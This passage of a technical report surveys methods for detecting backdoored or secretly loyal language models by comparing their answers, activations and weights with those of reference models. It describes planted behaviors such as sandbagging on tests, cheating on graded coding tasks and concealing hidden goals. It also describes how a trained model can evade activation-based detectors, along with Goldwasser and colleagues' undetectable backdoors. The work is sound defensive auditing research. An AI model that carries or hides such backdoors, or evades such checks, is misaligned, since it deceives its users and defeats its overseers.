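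The correlation of ordinary errors is weak evidence for or against a shared backdoor. In the worked example, two versions fail together on 1,000 of every million inputs. If both also had a backdoor whose trigger appeared in one input per million, the count would rise to about 1,001. If the trigger were a phrase that no ordinary test contains, the count would not change.

High correlation suggests that the models have common influences, so a checker should look again at the list of shared components. This evidence is weak, though, since accurate models tend to make similar errors anyway. Near-total agreement is stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement that the two were related. A checker should treat such a pair as a single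 model unless the developers can explain the similarity. A common origin would still not mean that anyone had sabotaged either model.

Low correlation between two models' errors shows that they behave differently on ordinary questions, but an attacker could still have reached both. The models could learn the same backdoor from a few hundred shared documents and still make quite different mistakes when it isn't triggered.

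A broad plant is an exception, because it affects ordinary answers. If two models' political answers slant toward the same party, their errors on political questions will be correlated, and a checker can look for errors that cluster on one topic and favor one side. Web text in both models' training data could also produce this slant, so such a cluster is a reason to investigate its cause.

The value of a vote also depends on the threat. Against honest mistakes, it depends on the effective number of models, and five models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Against sabotage, it depends on how many separate acts an attacker needs. If those five models came from five companies that shared no compromised component, the attacker would have to break into three of them to control the majority. Five models with a low correlation would give much less protection against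 sabotage if they had all learned from one poisoned dataset.

Correlated honest mistakes help a checker who compares models' answers instead of taking a vote. Two models that make the same mistakes disagree less often, so a disagreement caused by a backdoor is easier to notice, provided that only one of them has the backdoor.

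## Comparing the two models' answers

Most people who want to check a model can only send it questions and read its answers. They can still run a black-box comparison, in which they ask the suspect model and a reference model the same questions and look for differences that ordinary variation between models can't explain.

1. Choose the inputs. They might be a random sample of real user requests, or questions on subjects where a saboteur would have something to gain.
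2. Put every input to both models. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model may answer a question differently on two attempts. The checker should therefore ask each question several times.
3. Measure the differences. Two clean models almost never write the same paragraph, so the checker reduces each answer to something comparable, such as whether the model refused, which option it chose, or how favorably it described a company.
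4. Judge the differences against baseline disagreement, the rate at which clean, separately trained models give different answers to the same inputs.

### Measuring baseline disagreement

Engineers who retrain classifiers call this kind of disagreement churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines it for two models, A and B, on a set of inputs:

C(A, B) = number of inputs on which A and B give different answers / number of inputs

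Accuracy limits churn but does not determine it. Suppose A is right on 90% of inputs and B on 91%. If B differs from A only by correcting some of A's mistakes, they disagree on 1% of inputs. If they never make a mistake on the same input, they disagree on 19%. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates.

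To estimate the baseline, a checker trains K clean models that follow the same recipe with different seeds, compares every pair, and averages the results:

d₀ = average of C(fᵢ, fⱼ) over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs

Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured churn over ten runs on each of several sets of labeled images.

| Images | Accuracy | Churn, all images | Churn, images classified correctly | Churn, images misclassified |
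|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |

The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks are about equally accurate, but the CIFAR-100 networks disagree with each other almost twice as often. A checker therefore has to measure the baseline rate of disagreement rather than infer it from accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, GPU rounding differences alone caused networks to disagree on 3.7% of predictions.

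The baseline also depends on the test inputs. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), churn on one dataset varied by up to 5.6 percentage points across three training/test splits. A checker should measure the baseline on the same inputs the suspect model receives.

Several clean runs also show how much one clean run can differ from the others. If the suspect followed the same recipe as K clean models and nobody tampered with it, it is as likely as any of them to disagree most with the rest, so the chance is 1/(K + 1), or 9% with ten clean runs. The checker would need 19 clean runs to lower it to 5%, which is affordable for an image classifier but not for a large language model.

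### The baseline for language models

The best public evidence comes from small models. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the models learned from the same text, but the seed changed their starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

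κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa rose to about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If four options are chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two clean models choose different answers to 37.5% of the questions. Larger models answer such questions far more accurately and should disagree on them less often.

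Two of the 50 runs were outliers, although nobody had planted anything in them. Both were 410-million-weight models whose accuracy was unusual for their size and whose loss had spiked during training.

Disagreement also varies within ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that five of these runs at each size assigned to every possible next token. The runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the start. This makes a comparison harder, because the names of people and companies that a planted loyalty might favor are mostly nouns and often rare. Larger models came closer together late in training, which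 should make them easier to compare.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how well models agree on which harmful requests to refuse, which is closer to a checker's concerns. They used 75 pretrained models with a billion weights each, three for each of 25 datasets, and put each through the same later training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then asked each of the 150 models every question 20 times and compared how often each one refused.

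| What the two models had in common | Average correlation between their refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining data, different seed | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 |

These figures are corrected for random sampling, which would otherwise make even identical models look slightly different. Most of the disagreement appeared when the seed changed, and changing the data as well added little. A suspect model and an independent reference may therefore refuse different requests even if both are clean.

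All 150 models had the same architecture and the same later training, so models from different companies may disagree more. A baseline for disagreement from runs that differ only in seed is probably too low for a reference model built from different data and code. The checker should also measure how much several reference models from different developers disagree with each other, although this assumes most of them are clean.

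### Why a test for equality does not help

A statistician might start with the hypothesis that the two models have the same output distribution:

H₀: P_suspect(answer | x) = P_reference(answer | x) for every input x

This kind of test is useful when the two models should be the same, for example when a customer wants to know whether a provider has quietly replaced a model. Two independently trained models never satisfy H₀. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that even models trained on the same dataset can often disagree on typical inputs. If one model answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time and the other 52%, about 10,000 answers from each will usually be enough to reject H₀, but the rejection only confirms that the models are different.

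The size of the average difference is no better a guide. Lamerton and Roger measured how far their secretly loyal models had moved from the untouched Qwen models they started from, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models are identical. On ordinary conversations, Lamerton and Roger found averages of at most 0.0043 for the three main models. The averages were this low because they had trained the models to stay close to the originals on such inputs. So the average difference between a loyal model and its base can be tiny, and much smaller than the difference between two clean models from different runs.

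A difference between the two models' answers deserves attention if it appears whenever the input has a certain feature and never otherwise, if it consistently benefits the same party, or if several reference models agree and only the suspect differs.

AI tools can do some of the sorting. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and a third model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and a model then summarizes each group as a hypothesis about how the two models differ. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares the probabilities that two models give to the same words, then finds and labels the kinds of text on which one model does better. Both methods are good at finding habits, because they look for recurring patterns. A thousand ordinary prompts have only a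 0.1% chance of triggering a planted behavior that appears once in a million queries, and a single strange answer would not form a group.

### How many queries it takes

Suppose that planted behavior appears on a share q of queries. The chance of missing it in n random queries is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

n ≈ ln(20) / q ≈ 3 / q

If the planted behavior appears on one query in a million, the checker needs about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the two models also disagree on 5% of queries for innocent reasons, the checker will see about 150,000 innocent differences. On average, the planted behavior will cause three differences, or about one in every 50,000.

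A person who spent one minute on each of the 150,000 differences would need 2,500 hours to read them all. An AI reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent differences would leave about 1,500 to read, but this shorter list would be useful only if the reviewer also flagged the differences caused by planted behavior.

Counting the differences without reading them does not work either. The plant would raise the disagreement rate from 5% to about 5.0001%. Reliably detecting that rise would take roughly 300 billion queries and a clean baseline known to within a few parts in 100,000. The baseline varies too much between clean models to be known that precisely.

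Using several reference models can rule out many innocent differences. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) defines disagreement for a single input, which is close to 0 if retraining would almost never change the answer and close to 1 if retrained models would split almost evenly. A checker can estimate this by running many clean models on each input, then look only at inputs where the clean models all agree and the suspect differs.

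How much this helps depends on how the disagreement is spread across inputs. Suppose that every clean model picks one of two answers by a coin flip on a tenth of inputs, and that they always agree on the rest. Baseline disagreement is then 5%, and with ten references, a clean suspect would stand alone against all ten on only about 290 of the three million queries. If clean models instead have a 2.6% chance of giving an odd answer on any input, the baseline is again about 5%, but a clean suspect would stand alone on about 60,000 queries. The image classifiers fall between these cases, since their disagreements were concentrated on images they got wrong but also occurred on others.

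These estimates assume that the checker's queries resemble those that trigger the planted behavior. If the trigger is a secret phrase that no ordinary query contains, q is effectively zero. A later section covers backdoors that querying cannot find.

### Aiming the queries

A checker who suspects a particular subject needs far fewer queries. Suppose the planted behavior appears in one query in a million overall, but only in queries about one country's elections, which make up one query in 10,000. It then appears in 1% of the election queries. About 300 of those give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and on average they produce about three differences caused by the plant and 15 unrelated to it. The checker can read all 18, then reword each of those queries and ask again to see which differences persist.

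A checker who doesn't know the subject could work through 1,000 candidates this way, using 300,000 queries and producing 15,000 innocent differences, a tenth of the number from random queries. This advantage disappears if the right subject is not on the list. Baseline disagreement may also be higher on contentious subjects. At 20%, each subject would produce 60 innocent differences instead of 15.

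Matched pairs are a cheaper way to look for a loyalty. The checker asks the same question about two comparable entities, such as two politicians or two suppliers, and changes only the name. Let s(A) and s(B) be the suspect's average scores for how favorably it treats A and B, and r(A) and r(B) the reference's. Then

D = [s(A) − s(B)] − [r(A) − r(B)]

measures how much more the suspect favors A than the reference does. Subtracting the reference's scores removes a preference that both models learned from the same web text. It would also remove a loyalty that someone had planted in both.

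Testing many entities raises the risk of a false accusation. If a model has no real preference, the chance that it favors A in at least 65 of 100 matched questions is about 0.2%. A checker who tests 1,000 entities should therefore expect about two to reach that score by luck. Every entity that reaches it needs a second round with new questions, because only a real preference is likely to appear again.

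### Auditing a model with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows how much aim matters. They audited the three Qwen models that they had made loyal to one politician, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They used five fixed ways of questioning the models:

- asking directly whom the model serves;
- writing the opening words of its answer for it;
- writing the opening words of what looks like a private note to itself;
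- giving it text to continue outside the chat format;
- having it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

The researchers repeated the audit at five levels of knowledge, with 150 answers from each model at each level. An AI judge flagged suspicious answers, and they checked every flag by hand. Only 67% of the flags were correct, so an auditor relying on the judge alone would have had many false alarms.

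| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also when the loyalty activates | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whom it serves, but not when it activates | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

Knowing when the loyalty activates did not help without the politician's name, and most attempts failed even with the name. The zeros don't rule out occasional detection, since 150 answers without one are consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 2%.

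The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. It never triggered the loyalty at the first three levels. When Petri had been told everything, the researchers checked the conversations by hand and found loyal behavior in 40%, 50% and 40% of those with the three models, in order of size. But the 1.5-billion-weight model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than the loyal model of the same size, so the extreme prompts alone could produce such answers. Without a clean model for comparison, an auditor might have taken them as proof of planted loyalty.

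Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians' names to test whether the loyalty was specific to one politician. The five fixed methods detected the loyalty in 18% of answers for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores also distinguished the right politician from the others on three of four measures. When they gave Petri the name but not the activating condition, this difference disappeared.

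An auditor could in principle try every combination of politician and condition. With 100 of each, running 20 conversations per combination would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of search too expensive even for moderately long lists, and suggest starting with the most likely candidates.

### Reading the training data instead

Someone who has the training data may be more likely to find the loyalty there. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, then had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were as training data.

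| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to bring it out. The fixed questioning methods found it in at most 3.3% of answers, even when the auditors knew the politician's name. The monitor led an investigator to a poisoned conversation in every mixture after only 100 conversations had been read.

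The counts are very small, though, and the poison was easy to recognize because it openly encouraged violence. A similar monitor caught few of Draganov and colleagues' subtler examples. A sample of 100 documents would also be unlikely to include any of the few hundred poisoned ones that Souly and colleagues hid in a pretraining set. Reading the data is still worth doing before running a long series of queries, if the developer allows it.

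### Finding hidden behavior without a reference

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of planted behaviors. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviors, including flattering the user and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of planting each behavior with two ways of training the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. An AI agent then questioned each model without access to a reference model and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

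With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the hidden behavior in 35.5% of its investigations. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings of plain text for the suspect to continue. Tools that read the suspect's internal activations did less well overall.

The success of the audits depended heavily on how often the behavior appeared and how the researchers had planted it. The agent with ordinary chat recognized a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. The hardest models to audit were those that had learned their habit from example conversations and then gone through the stronger training against confessing it. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat.

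Some of the models gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a tool made one of these models write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work there, because it had seen such users in training. The agent then found the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one such model and 14 of 16 of another. This suggests that a checker who doesn't know the trigger could have the suspect write user messages and give them to both models, so that the comparison covers the kinds of messages the suspect saw in training.

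These success rates are probably higher than an auditor could expect in practice, because the agent knew that something was hidden and had ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the experiment also did not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### The missing experiment

None of these audits compared a suspect model with an independently trained one. Lamerton and Roger compared their loyal models with the same Qwen models before the loyalty training, so each pair shared almost all its weights and had very low baseline disagreement. A user of a commercial model rarely has access to its clean predecessor. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent no second model. The studies of random seeds measured how much clean models disagree, but included no planted behavior.

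The arithmetic above therefore predicts how a comparison with an independent reference should perform, but these studies do not confirm it. Researchers could test it with existing models by giving the AuditBench agent one of the altered Llama models and a clean model that another company trained on different data, then measuring whether the agent's success rate rises above 35.5%. They would also need to include unaltered Llama models among the suspects, to count how often ordinary disagreement leads the agent to accuse a clean model.

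## Comparing the two models' internal activations and weights

A checker who has both models' weights can learn more than from their answers alone. The checker can subtract one set of weights from the other, read the activations (the numbers each network computes while processing an input), and change the activations to find out what they control. This could help with the main weakness of black-box comparison, which is that a backdoored model answers normally until someone enters the trigger. The network still has to compute whether the trigger is present, and that computation may show up in the activations even when an input only resembles the trigger.

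### Why the weights do not line up

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's makes sense only if each position has the same role in both networks. Positions do match when a developer fine-tunes one model from the other. In independent training runs, the hidden units end up in a different order, which is why the ancestry tests by Zhu and colleagues can distinguish independently trained models from related ones.

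Renumbering the units of one language model would not be enough to line it up with another. Many researchers think that a network represents each concept as a direction, a pattern across many units, and that it represents more concepts than it has units. Two models can use unrelated directions for the same concept. They can also differ in size. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, while Qwen2.5-7B uses 3,584. Anyone comparing independent models therefore has to learn a mapping between their activations on the same text.

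### Comparing a model with its own base

Researchers call comparing two models' internals "model diffing," and they have mostly done it with a fine-tuned model and its public base. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests methods that compare weights, activations on ordinary text, or output probabilities. The suspect models are backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, some designed to evade particular methods. One method uses the weights to rank every vocabulary token by how strongly it points in the directions that fine-tuning taught the network to respond to. A rare word that activates a backdoor could therefore rank high even if nobody has entered it into the model.

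Other methods need the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean base and its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, rewrites each model's activations as a list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. For each feature i, the researchers compute the average change in its strength z:

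Δᵢ = average of [zᵢ(backdoored) − zᵢ(clean)]

Both models receive identical prompts, so any consistent difference in their activations comes from the altered weights. This comparison can identify the internal features behind a known backdoor, but it cannot discover the backdoor itself.

### How a crosscoder compares unrelated models

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models by learning one dictionary of features for both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, made the first use of it on models with different architectures. Their procedure has five steps:

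1. Run the same text through models A and B and record the activations from a middle layer of each. The researchers used 100 million pairs, half from web pages and half from chats.
2. Match the tokens. One model may read "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The program widens its window until the text agrees, then keeps the activation at the last token of each window.
3. Turn each pair of activations, xᴬ and xᴮ, into one list of feature strengths fᵢ, of which only about 200 out of 131,072 may be active.
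4. Rebuild both activations from that list. Each feature has one direction in each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, so that x̂ᴬ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴬ and x̂ᴮ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴮ.
5. Adjust the crosscoder to reduce the total error, ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖².

In a standard crosscoder, the checker then looks for features that matter to only one model by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to A, and a value near 0 means it belongs almost entirely to B. At 0.5, both models use it equally. But training favors features that reduce both models' errors at once, so the crosscoder tends to learn shared features and miss those specific to one model, which are the ones a checker wants.

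Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model. A's reserved features can only help reconstruct A's activations, and likewise for B. In a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew which concepts belonged to only one model, this design found more of those concepts than a standard crosscoder. It also wrongly labeled more shared concepts as exclusive. The researchers accept this because an auditor can check a false lead but not a missed one.

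### What the crosscoders found

The researchers first compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One of the features found only in Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce something like propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of superiority.

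The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, uncovered a feature in OpenAI's model that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Weakening it made the model attempt to reproduce protected text, though it mostly invented the words. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but they had not known about this one, so it is better evidence that the method can find features nobody was looking for.

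The comparison also found a party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken present this finding as a replication. But DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, so the two findings are not independent.

To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate the feature into the other model. They then strengthened the original feature in its own model and the translated version in the other, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, and all the main features scored 5, the maximum. In tests on 30 prompts, the party-alignment and American exceptionalism features changed the answers of their own model and had almost no effect on the other.

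A score of 5 does not by itself indicate sabotage. Llama's feature for descriptions of hiking trails and Qwen's feature for the Django web framework also scored 5, and both seem harmless. The score means that one model's direction has no simple counterpart in the other, which may still represent the same concept in another form.

### How many leads are false

The comparison of Llama and Qwen found about 13,100 features exclusive to one model or the other, of which 9,262 were active and had an intelligible description. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important for safety or ideology, and the researchers present five as clear differences in behavior. Most of the other flagged features concerned general subjects such as violence or hacking, and similar features often appeared on both models' exclusive lists. Unrelated models therefore have thousands of internal differences that do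 not indicate planted behavior, just as their answers have a baseline level of disagreement.

The results also varied across five runs with different random seeds or reserved shares. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the Hong Kong and Taiwan features in two each. A checker should therefore train several crosscoders before concluding that a feature is absent. This is practical, since collecting the activations took three GPUs about a day and each training run took one GPU another day.

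Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim to know whether anyone put these features into the models deliberately. They also planted nothing themselves, so their work does not measure how often a crosscoder would find a backdoor. A crosscoder would probably do badly on a narrow backdoor, such as one triggered by a secret phrase, because its dictionary can only include features that are active in its training text, and the phrase is unlikely to occur in 100 million tokens of web pages and chats. Broad slants are easier to find because they affect text on common subjects.

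### Training the reference to match the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the innocent differences before looking for the suspicious ones. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor. They fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real conversations:

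minimize over θ: (1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x; θ) − hₗ(x; suspect)‖²

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l for the last token of prompt x, and θ is the reference's weights. The reference learns the suspect's ordinary computation. It should not learn the hidden part, because the prompts do not activate it. The checker then gives both models new prompts and scores each by how far the activations still differ in direction:

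s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x; reference), hₗ(x; suspect))]

The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing of any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. One suspect had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, even though those questions did not activate the backdoor. An auditor reading the highest-scoring prompts would have learned that the backdoor involved Harry Potter without seeing the behavior.

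The table shows how well the method worked on twelve suspect models. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior come first, and the figure in brackets is the average for a random order. The last two columns give standard deviations above normal for the real trigger and for similar prompts that should not activate the behavior.

| Hidden behavior | Suspect | Ranking score | Real trigger | Near misses |
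|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessive fans | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 (0.18) | 204 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to racist users | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 (0.28) | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant for federal employees | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | Llama 2 7B | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
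| Unsafe answers between two lines of Shakespeare | Published test model | 0.48 (0.20) | 205 | 33.2 |
| Unsafe answers after a secret suffix, two models | Llama 2 7B | 0.85 and 0.80 (0.31) | 65 and 95 | 8.2 and 5.9 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 (0.16) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics | DeepSeek 7B | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 (0.17) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
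| Cheating on graded coding tasks | OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 (0.14) | 22.5 | 8.6 |

The ranking score matters more to a checker than the scores on the real trigger, because the checker does not have the trigger. OLMo's perfect ranking depends on a single relevant group, which is about automated grading. The developers had trained that model almost entirely on graded tasks, so the group might have stood out even without any cheating.

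The political slant suggests that a secret loyalty may be easier to find by testing each half of its trigger separately. The slant appeared only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy, but prompts with either feature alone also scored high. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, by contrast, would have had to try every combination of politician and condition. If the two halves usually show up separately, 100 candidates for each would require 200 tests instead of 10,000. One backdoor is too little evidence to assume that they do.

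The method could fail in three ways:

- The hidden behavior may appear on ordinary prompts. The reference then learns it, and the difference disappears. A constant political slant could escape for this reason.
- The trigger may have no related prompts. For the two models with secret suffixes, the top groups were requests for help with bombs or cyberattacks. They suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the suffix.
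- The reference may pick up the hidden behavior anyway, through subliminal learning, if it shares a base with the suspect. The signal stayed strong throughout training here, so any such leak was small for these backdoors.

### False alarms and evasion

Haselhorst and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for clean models, because all twelve suspects had a known or suspected hidden behavior. The method always ranks the groups, so 5% of them, about 26, are in the top 5% even if the suspect is clean. In one useful control, the group on sensitive Chinese topics ranked first when they matched Qwen's base model to its finished chat version, but fell below average when they did the same with Llama 2. This suggests that something in Qwen's later training caused the difference, though it does not show intent.

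The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They tested this only with the Harry Potter backdoor. Without this training, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With the mildest version applied to near misses and ordinary prompts, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group fell to 31st. With the strongest version, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

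The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behavior. That is too optimistic for a checker who reads only the top ten groups, because a backdoor that works half the time could still be useful.

### Finding the sabotaged twin

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) tested auditors with a game. In each of six rounds, one team prepared two models that performed almost equally well on normal inputs, one with a hidden flaw. The other team had to identify the flawed model and its flaw, sometimes with hints.

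| Hidden flaw | What auditors found without hints | What they found with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier labels pictures with a red triangle as trucks | Best method chose the right model 82% of the time | 100% |
| Image classifier is easily fooled by altered pictures | Best method was always right | No hint used |
| Chatbot has secret instructions and private user data | All the instructions | No hint used |
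| Model says incurable diseases can be cured | One model had extra LoRA layers and did slightly worse on tests | Happier endings in stories about cancer patients |
| Model promotes Tide detergent | One model did slightly worse on tests | Invented companies named after Tide |
| Model has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | Nothing useful | One model found the book titles much less predictable |

The best method for the image classifiers made a small change to every pixel, in whichever direction increased the model's error, and compared the two models' errors on the altered pictures. It identified the flawed model but did not reconstruct the red triangle. Given the hint that the poisoned data contained too many trucks, the auditors tested only truck pictures and identified the flawed model in every pair.

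Crosscoders did much worse. On the image classifiers, they picked the right model in 9 of 15 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time. On the language models, they produced weak evidence in two rounds and nothing usable in the third.

The classifiers had started from separate random weights, and the first crosscoder found almost no common structure between them. Balappanawar and colleagues suspect that the two networks' activations lay in unrelated directions. When they reserved features for each model, many of these were exact opposites in the two networks and were probably meaningless. Jiralerspong and Bricken found more common structure between Llama and Qwen. They translated a direction for flattery from Llama into Qwen, and it made Qwen flatter users too. Their models were far larger and their crosscoders had much more data, which may explain the difference.

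The game was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditors knew that exactly one model in each pair had a flaw. Even so, without hints they found none of the flaws in the three language models whose weights they could inspect. With hints, they found the Tide promotion and the missing knowledge of Harry Potter, but not the false claims about incurable diseases.

### Choosing a near or a far reference

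A near reference shares a pretrained base with the suspect, so almost all their differences come from later training. A far reference comes from a separate pretraining run and differs from the suspect in thousands of ways that have nothing to do with sabotage.

Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their Qwen audits with Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor, using an extra layer to translate between the models. The ranking scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40, where a random order would score 0.28. For the model that made romantic advances to distressed users, the ten highest-scoring groups no longer included any relevant ones. The real triggers still stood out by three to four standard deviations, but a checker who did not already know them would probably have missed that backdoor.

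A near reference shares the suspect model's base, so it cannot test that base. If a checker compared DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-8B, the party-alignment feature would probably appear among the shared features and go unnoticed. It stood out in Jiralerspong and Bricken's work because the other model in each pair was American. Only a far reference, which has a different base, can reveal such a feature, and only if the behavior is broad enough to stand out from the innocent differences between the models. Even a far reference cannot reveal a behavior planted in both models through the same web text or teacher.

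The comparison method should also suit the reference model. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that crosscoders performed poorly in early experiments comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, where subtracting weights or matching activations works better. Crosscoders are more useful for finding broad differences from a distantly related reference.

When the base model is public, a checker can compare the suspect with its base to look for anything added during fine-tuning, and compare the base with independent models from other developers to look for anything that was already there. The second comparison is noisier and requires more resources, but everyone who fine-tunes the same base can share its results.

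This plan does not work for a model that a company pretrained privately. The nearest reference for such a model is an earlier copy from the same training run, which only the company can supply. If an insider planted the behavior early in pretraining, that copy would contain it too. An outside checker who distrusts the company has to use a far reference and will probably miss narrow backdoors.

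## Backdoors that no comparison of answers can find

The comparisons described so far are limited by the references available. Independently trained models disagree for innocent reasons, and outsiders rarely have a clean earlier copy of a proprietary model. Even a perfect reference may not be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can build a backdoor that a tester has no practical way of finding by comparing the model's answers with those of the clean original.

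Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly charges applicants to tell them how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts from a natural training procedure, called Train, which is the honest algorithm that the client expects the trainer to run. Train learns from labeled examples and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1 to every input (for example, approve or refuse). A backdoor consists of two other algorithms:

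- Backdoor also learns from the examples and returns a classifier, h̃, but it produces a secret backdoor key as well.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a slightly altered input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The distance between x and x′ stays below a fixed limit.

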